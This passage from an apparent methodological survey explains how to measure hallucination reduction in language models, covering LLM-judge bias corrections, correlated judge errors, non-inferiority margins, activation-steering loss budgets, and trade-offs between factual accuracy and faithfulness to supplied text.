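Lee and colleagues' results look worse for judges. They tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none gave a corrected estimate with a lower variance than the human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did. These results are for the Rogan–Gladen correction, though. In large samples PPI++ is never worse than the human labels alone, so the same judges might still have saved some labelling.

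Evaluators can also choose which answers people label. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes running the judge on every output and assigning more human ratings to the kinds of output where the judge's ratings are unreliable. The gain may be small. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, labelling a uniform random sample gave a variance only about 8% higher than the ideal allocation. Evaluators who label some kinds of answer more often have to weight the results to compensate. Labelling only the answers that the judge flagged would reveal its false alarms but none of its misses.

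### Estimating without trusted labels

Sometimes nobody can supply trusted labels, perhaps because the claims are too specialised. Latent class models try to estimate the hallucination rate from the votes of several judges. The best-known version, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, makes three assumptions:

- Each answer belongs to a hidden true class, here hallucinated or sound.
- Each judge has its own fixed error rates for each class.
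- Among answers of the same class, the judges' errors are independent. Knowing that one judge missed a hallucination tells you nothing about whether another did.

A program then searches for the hallucination rate and error rates that make the observed votes most likely. With two judges, there are five unknowns: the hallucination rate, two sensitivities and two specificities. The votes provide only three independent figures, because there are four possible combinations and their shares must add up to 100%. With three judges, there are seven unknowns and seven independent figures.

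Under the independence assumption, judges vote alike more often than chance only because they are responding to the same hidden truth. For two judges, the covariance of their votes is

π(1 − π) × J₁ × J₂

Three judges give three such equations, and a fourth describes how all three judges vary together. Ameur and colleagues prove that these equations and each judge's average flagging rate determine the hallucination rate if every judge is better than chance. Without that condition, the votes would fit equally well with the labels "hallucinated" and "sound" reversed. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the majority vote to decide which label is which.

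Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if researchers apply them to two populations with different true rates. The original and altered models could serve as the two populations, but each test must have the same error rates in both, and this isn't true in the hedging example. The method also fails if the intervention doesn't change the true rate.

The assumption that judges' errors are independent can fail even without an intervention. Suppose 20% of answers are hallucinated, but half of these repeat misconceptions so common that every judge treats them like sound answers. The votes will then look the same as if only 10% of answers were hallucinated and the judges' errors were independent. The model will fit the votes perfectly but estimate 10%, and adding judges that miss the same misconceptions won't correct the estimate.

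LLM judges are likely to share blind spots because they learn from much of the same text, and some train on the output of other models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to checking faithfulness. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong on 51, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.39. With k judges, the number of effectively independent votes is

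k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges amounted to about 2.2 effective votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Using the Dawid–Skene model or weighting judges by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 judges on the same kinds of task and still found only about two effective votes.

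These tests may exaggerate the problem. A third of Kohli's items came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that a minority of people also chose. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of a three-judge estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges became more dependent. An error of 3.4 points is tolerable for a rough estimate but too large for measuring a five-point effect. Having people label a random 10% of the outputs kept the average error at or below one point, and Ameur and colleagues recommend this over a panel of judges when there is money for it.

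Without any labels, an evaluator can report a range for the hallucination rate. If the judge flags 20% of answers, its specificity is 0.90 and its sensitivity is between 0.60 and 0.85, then the true rate is between 13.3% and 20%. The evaluator can't work out the sensitivity limits from the votes and has to get them from another source, such as earlier tests of the judge on similar text.

### When several ratings are defensible

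All these methods assume that each answer has one true label. Lee and colleagues, for example, assume that people agree or that a rule set in advance resolves their disagreements. A quality such as fluency may not fall into separate classes at all. *AGORA* (2026) shows that if quality varies continuously, the Dawid–Skene model keeps some error however many items it is given.

One option is to estimate how people's ratings are distributed. If 60% of suitable readers would call a sentence fluent, the value to estimate for that sentence is 0.6, and prediction-powered inference can average these values as easily as yes-or-no labels. The method still needs ratings from those readers, because a panel of judges is a poor substitute. Li and colleagues found that 32 judges reproduced the distribution of human labels only about as accurately as two to four randomly chosen people would.

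An evaluator can also let annotators mark an answer as arguable, which avoids the forced choices that Guerdan and colleagues criticise. Suppose people label 200 answers from the original model and find 30 clear hallucinations and 20 arguable ones. The hallucination rate is 15% if only the clear cases count and 25% if both do. More labels would make each figure more precise but would not remove the gap between them.

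If the model then hedges more, people might find 15 clear hallucinations and 35 arguable ones. The lower figure halves to 7.5%, while the upper one stays at 25%. The intervention would therefore appear to work if only confident errors were counted, but not if all false statements were.

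## Testing whether an intervention is worth its cost

To decide whether a reduction in hallucination justifies any resulting losses in other qualities, an evaluator needs a numerical claim, written down before the test. For example, the claim might be that the share of answers containing a hallucination falls by at least 5 percentage points, while the share that readers call fluent falls by no more than 3 points and coverage by no more than 5. Fluency and coverage are the protected qualities, and the largest loss the evaluator would accept on each is its margin.

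The intervention passes only if the evidence supports every part of the claim. Requiring that more qualities be preserved gives users more assurance, but it also makes a good intervention more likely to fail by chance.

### Why "no significant loss" is not enough

Papers often report that an intervention caused no significant loss of fluency. This means only that chance could explain the measured difference, and in a small test chance could explain even a large difference.

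Suppose readers label the answers to N prompts as fluent or not, before and after an intervention. If L answers lose the "fluent" label and G gain it, the change is (G − L)/N, with a 95% confidence interval of about

(G − L)/N ± 1.96 × √(G + L − (G − L)²/N) / N

The table applies this to four invented tests with a margin of 3 points.

| Prompts | Lost the label | Gained the label | Change, in points | 95% interval | Significant loss? | Loss under 3 points? |
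|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 4 | −3.0 | −9.5 to +3.5 | No | Unknown |
| 1,000 | 40 | 30 | −1.0 | −2.6 to +0.6 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 150 | 100 | −1.0 | −1.6 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 500 | 60 | 20 | −8.0 | −11.4 to −4.6 | Yes | No |

The test with 100 prompts found no significant loss, but the true loss could be as large as 9.5 points. The test with 5,000 prompts found a significant loss, but it was at most 1.6 points, which this evaluator had agreed to accept. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, has real results like the second. Four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin.

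Medical researchers have the same problem when a new treatment is cheaper or gentler than the old one and only needs to be about as effective. They use non-inferiority trials, which *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022) describes as an extension of ordinary trials. An ordinary trial tests the assumption that the two treatments are equally good, while a non-inferiority trial tests the assumption that the new one is worse by at least a set margin. Researchers can reject the latter assumption only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin, so too little data counts against the new treatment instead of in its favour.

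Medical researchers also make the mistake of claiming non-inferiority because a test for a difference found no significant one. Seven of the 16 studies in *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* did this.

A proper test can need thousands of prompts. Suppose an intervention changes the fluency label on 10% of answers, equally in both directions, so that it has no overall effect. An evaluator would need about 2,000 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that the loss in fluency is under 2 percentage points, and about 8,000 to show that it is under 1 point.

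### Choosing the margin

An evaluator who has already seen an interval of −6 to +1 can always decide that 7 points is a reasonable margin. The European Medicines Agency therefore recommends fixing the margin in the trial's protocol and justifying it on both clinical and statistical grounds. In AI research, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) preregistered a margin of 2 points of accuracy for one comparison and kept it for the later ones. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of edits to models' internal states, a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points after the results were in. All five comparisons fell within it, and the researchers rightly labelled the analysis exploratory because the margin was chosen late.

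The margin, or largest acceptable loss of fluency, can be fixed early and still be unreasonable. One approach in medicine requires a new drug to keep a good part of the old drug's benefit over a placebo, typically at least half. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* explains this method and mentions a trial with a margin of 15 points, which would be very generous for fluency. There is no placebo for a language model, but an evaluator could measure the gap in fluency between the model and the cheaper one its users would otherwise choose, and allow the intervention to remove a fraction of that gap. The evaluator could also ask readers how large a drop in fluency they notice.

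Another option is to leave the decision to the reader. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin its data support instead of a pass or fail. For the 1,000-prompt test in the table, that margin would be about 2.6 points.

### Steering within a loss budget

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied this kind of test to contrastive activation addition, one of the steering methods in the Macocco study. The experiment covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviours: hallucination, sycophancy, refusal, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for short-term reward, and coordination with other AIs. Raj calls the margin a loss budget and tried budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. The procedure was:

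1. For each behaviour, average the difference between the model's internal states on answers that show the behaviour and on answers that don't. This gives the steering direction.
2. Choose the layer where steering changes the behaviour most on a validation set.
3. At that layer, try four strengths towards the behaviour and four away from it. Measure accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation).
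4. Discard any strength for which the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy goes beyond the budget on any of the three tests. Of the rest, keep the strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if none is left.
5. Freeze the setting and test it on new questions. It survives if the behaviour still moves the intended way and all three accuracies pass the same rule again.

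With four models, seven behaviours and two directions, there were 56 settings to choose for each budget.

| Loss budget | Settings with any steering | Survived both tests | Share of steered settings | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Steering changed behaviour about as much on new questions as on the validation questions. On average, it moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.5 points on the validation questions and 12.4 points on the new ones. With the 1-point accuracy budget, 23 of the 24 steered settings still changed the behaviour on the new questions, but only nine kept all three accuracies within the budget.

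Some of those failures probably happened because the samples were small. Each accuracy test used at most 1,500 new questions. If steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, the interval extends about 1.1 points either side of the estimate, so a harmless setting would often fail a 1-point budget. Raj acknowledges this. Choosing the strongest setting that passes also favours settings that passed by luck, which is a good reason for the second test.

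The 3-point budget covered only the three accuracy tests. Raj also measured two other qualities at the settings chosen under that budget. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.63%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell by an average of 10.24 points. Only 14 of the 56 settings had a significant drop on GSM8K. But each setting was tested on just 64 questions, so one answer changes the score by 1.6 points, and the lack of a significant drop in the other 42 is not evidence that they were harmless.

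Raj also had the models write free-form answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, without being told which answers came from steered models. Sycophancy scores followed the steering, averaging 1.35 when models were steered away from it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered towards it. Hallucination scores averaged 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so steering a model away from hallucination seems to have made it hallucinate slightly more.

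The same settings had looked better in a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where steering away from hallucination worked in three of the four models. The rise in the free answers might not be real, because it is small and Raj did not check the judge's scores against people's. But the free answers show no sign of the improvement that the multiple-choice results suggested.

When Raj steered Llama 3.1 towards hallucination, five of its 24 answers had not ended after 4,096 tokens, and neither had seven when Raj steered it away from refusal. Raj removed these answers without scoring them, along with their counterparts from the other conditions, which keeps the comparison of behaviour fair. But a test of fluency should count an answer that doesn't end as a failure.

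### Control directions

Any disturbance to a model's internal states will change some of its answers, and a few of the changes will be improvements. An evaluator can therefore test whether a steering direction is related to hallucination by comparing its effects with those of directions that should be meaningless.

Raj used three kinds of control, with 20 directions of each kind for every steered setting. Some were random vectors of the same length as the real one. Others came from running the real procedure on example answers with randomly swapped labels. The rest were random vectors scaled to disturb the model's token probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the real direction did. The real directions moved the behaviour by 12.4 points on average, while the average for each kind of control stayed within 1.5 points of zero in every model. In about a quarter of the settings, though,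 the real direction did not clearly beat the strongest of its label-swapped versions.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) reports a similar check aimed at hallucination. The researchers took internal states from a run where the model answered a prompt correctly and copied them into a run where it hallucinated on the same prompt. This corrected 8 of 24 answers. States from a correct answer to a different prompt corrected 6 of 48, and states from another hallucinated answer to the same prompt corrected 3 of 24. The effect therefore seems specific to states from a correct answer to the same prompt, but the numbers are very small. Even at the layer where the method worked best, an eighth of the outputs were neither correct nor hallucinated, and such outputs could be incoherent or off topic.

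Other interventions need controls too. The fine-tuning study used a good one, randomly chosen claims, which produced about half of the gain in precision. For a retrieval system, an evaluator could add irrelevant passages of the same length as the retrieved ones to the prompt.

### Answers repaired and answers broken

Average accuracy hides how many answers an intervention changed. Suppose a model answers 500 questions before and after an intervention, with these results:

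| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 330 | 170 | 500 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 66%, a net gain of 6 points. Of the 200 wrong answers, 60 become right, a repair rate of 30%, and of the 300 right answers, 30 become wrong, a harm rate of 10%. By the formula used above for fluency, the 95% interval for the net gain is 2.3 to 9.7 points. The improvement is statistically significant, but the true gain could be less than 5 points.

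If a is the accuracy before the intervention, then

net gain = (1 − a) × repair rate − a × harm rate

The same two rates would reduce the accuracy of a better model. If it started at 90%, the change would be 0.10 × 30% − 0.90 × 10%, a loss of 6 points. These rates break even at a starting accuracy of 75%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this matters especially for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. According to *Correction and Corruption* (2026), at a starting accuracy of 95%, no repair rate can offset a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5%. Much of the evidence on interventions comes from small models, so a method that helped one of them could easily make a frontier model worse.

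*Correction and Corruption* counts both the answers corrected and the answers made wrong on 500 arithmetic problems. When Llama 3.2 was given a Mistral model's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the Mistral model was given Llama 3.2's solutions, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

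A nearly unchanged average can also hide many changes to individual answers, including new errors that users would notice. When Amatya and colleagues compared their FactGRPO model before and after the last stage of its training, 38 TruthfulQA answers had gone from wrong to right and 42 from right to wrong.

Systems that check and rewrite a draft can do harm that is easy to overlook. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes one that rewrote any claim its verifier rejected. The first drafts contained 284 hallucinations, and only 32 of the 1,920 final answers contained a genuine error. But 76 rejected claims remained in the final answers in some form, and 27 of those had originally been correct. Scoring only the first drafts would miss this. The system also weakened some medically defensible claims until they passed the verifier,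 because the documents it searched did not support them.

If the model can decline to answer, these counts should include "declined" as a third outcome, since turning a wrong answer into a refusal is less useful than correcting it. If the model picks its tokens at random, some answers will change without any intervention, and running the original model twice shows how many.

### Comparing methods on equal terms

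If a paper tunes the strength of its own method but runs a rival at its default strength, the difference in results reflects the tuning as much as the method. It is fairer to run each method at a range of strengths and compare them where they reduce hallucination by the same amount. The method that loses less fluency at that point is better, at least for users who want that much reduction. Gong and colleagues made this kind of comparison for informativeness, plotting a curve for each method and comparing the curves at equal factuality. If two curves cross, the better method depends on how much reduction the user wants.

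The comparison should include asking the model for the desired behaviour in a prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with up to 500 concepts that the models had to bring into their answers. It plotted how strongly the models expressed the concept against an average of 11 side effects, including losses of fluency, knowledge and truthfulness. Activation steering could express a concept more strongly than a prompt could, but no steering method did so without causing more side effects. Steering may therefore be worth using when a prompt isn't enough.

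This result concerns injected concepts, and the average gives every side effect equal weight, which few users would choose. But the obvious equivalent for hallucination is a prompt that tells models to answer only from the supplied passage. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such a prompt. On passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, it raised the average score from 60.3 to 62.5. On ordinary passages the score hardly changed, and the models processed only 3% more tokens. A more complicated method should have to perform better than this prompt.

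The models should also be compared at the same coverage. In the earlier example, an intervention made a model decline 40 of 100 questions and get 45 of the other 60 right. The original model could also decline the 40 questions on which its answers varied most between attempts. If it then got 45 of the remaining 60 right, the intervention would have added nothing. In Amatya and colleagues' results for 1,000 SimpleQA questions, FLAME, one of the fine-tuning methods they retrained, raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5%. But it did so by making the model decline 85.1% of the questions instead of 81.2%, and the number of right answers fell from 34 to 32.

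A fair comparison also equalises computation, because a method that gets several attempts at each answer has an advantage over a model that gets one. Lee and colleagues propose Accept-or-Repair, which checks whether the model's answer appears in the passage and, if it doesn't, generates up to two replacements by contrastive decoding. This takes 1.71 times as many tokens as answering once. To test whether the extra attempts alone explained the gain, they replaced contrastive decoding with ordinary sampling. The average score dropped by 3.0 to 3.9 points, so contrastive decoding accounted for part of the gain.

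Huang recommends reporting the computation needed to prepare a method separately from the computation needed to run it. Applying a steering vector takes almost no computation, but finding the right layer and strength can take a lot.

### Prompts unlike the tuning data

Researchers usually choose the intervention strength using one kind of prompt, but users write many kinds. Yang and colleagues tuned their methods on English prompts and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows some of their results for the smaller Gemma model. GPT-4o mini scored both qualities from 0 to 2, and each figure is the change from the unsteered model's score in the same language.

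| Method | Gain in concept, English | Gain in concept, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR steering | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer steering | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Average-difference steering | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

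The intended effect of these methods carried over almost unchanged. The loss of fluency more than doubled for three of them, though LoRA's remained small. Of the 13 methods that had a worthwhile effect in English, nine reduced fluency more in the other languages, and 11 made the output stray further from what the prompt asked for. An evaluator who checked only that the intervention still worked on new prompts would have missed these larger side effects.

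For hallucination, the new prompts should include different subjects and answer lengths as well as other languages.

### Losing faithfulness to a supplied text

Interventions that make a model more reliable at stating facts learned in training can make it worse at using information in its prompt. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on two Llama 2 chat models in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* They supplied invented facts and asked questions that depended on them. In one example, they told the model that Stan Lee created the television show WWE Velocity and that the official language of the United States is German, then asked for the official language of the country where the spouse of the show's creator is a citizen. The answer faithful to the prompt is German.

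The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. For the questions about invented facts, the prompt included ten worked examples. ICD contrasts the model with a version deliberately made to hallucinate, and TruthX edits the model's internal states.

| Method | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Questions about invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 81.3% |
| DoLa | 32.9% | 66.5% |
| ICD | 46.3% | 64.9% |
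| ITI | 37.0% | 67.5% |
| TruthX | 54.2% | 32.7% |

TruthX raised TruthfulQA scores the most and reduced faithfulness by far the most. DoLa and ITI lowered both scores, though DoLa beat the original model on two other TruthfulQA metrics. Bi and colleagues attribute the loss of faithfulness to overconfidence in what the model learned in training. As evidence, they found that the methods made tokens for the remembered answer more probable and tokens for the answer supplied in the prompt less probable. Some of the drop may instead come from weaker reasoning, since the questions take several steps. Asking similar questions with true facts in the prompt would help to separate the two causes.

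Later tests found the same conflict in both directions. In *Two Birds with One Stone*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on TruthfulQA, which raised its true × informative score from 59.5 to 64.3 but cut its score on a faithfulness test from 15.1 to 3.5. Fine-tuning on the faithfulness data raised that score to 20.1 but lowered true × informative to 46.8. The paper proposes editing internal states that serve both qualities and offers a proof that such states must exist. But the proof assumes that any blend of a factual state and a faithful one is both factual and faithful, which is nearly the same as assuming its conclusion.

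Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of pushing models to rely on the passage. Across six models, context-aware decoding raised the average score on passages that contradicted the models' training from 60.3 to 68.1, but lowered it on ordinary passages from 74.7 to 72.6. It corrected 22.0% of the wrong answers about contradictory passages, but changed 12.2% of the right answers about ordinary passages to wrong ones. Accept-or-Repair avoided most of this harm by leaving an answer alone if it already appeared in the passage. It raised the scores to 72.8 on contradictory passages and 77.0 on ordinary ones, and changed only 4 of 24,639 right answers about ordinary passages to wrong ones. The trade-off was therefore largely avoidable for short answers that a program can look up in the text, but a summary that rephrases its source would need a different check.

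Whether a loss of faithfulness to a passage is a drawback depends on whether the user wants the passage's answer or the true one. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that strong correction helps a model resist misleading passages, while weak correction preserves its use of good ones, so no fixed strength suits both. An evaluation therefore needs several kinds of passage, with a separate score for each. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for controlling how models use context, is a reasonable template. In two of its three datasets, a third of the passages contain the right answer, a third conflict with what the model learned and a third are irrelevant.
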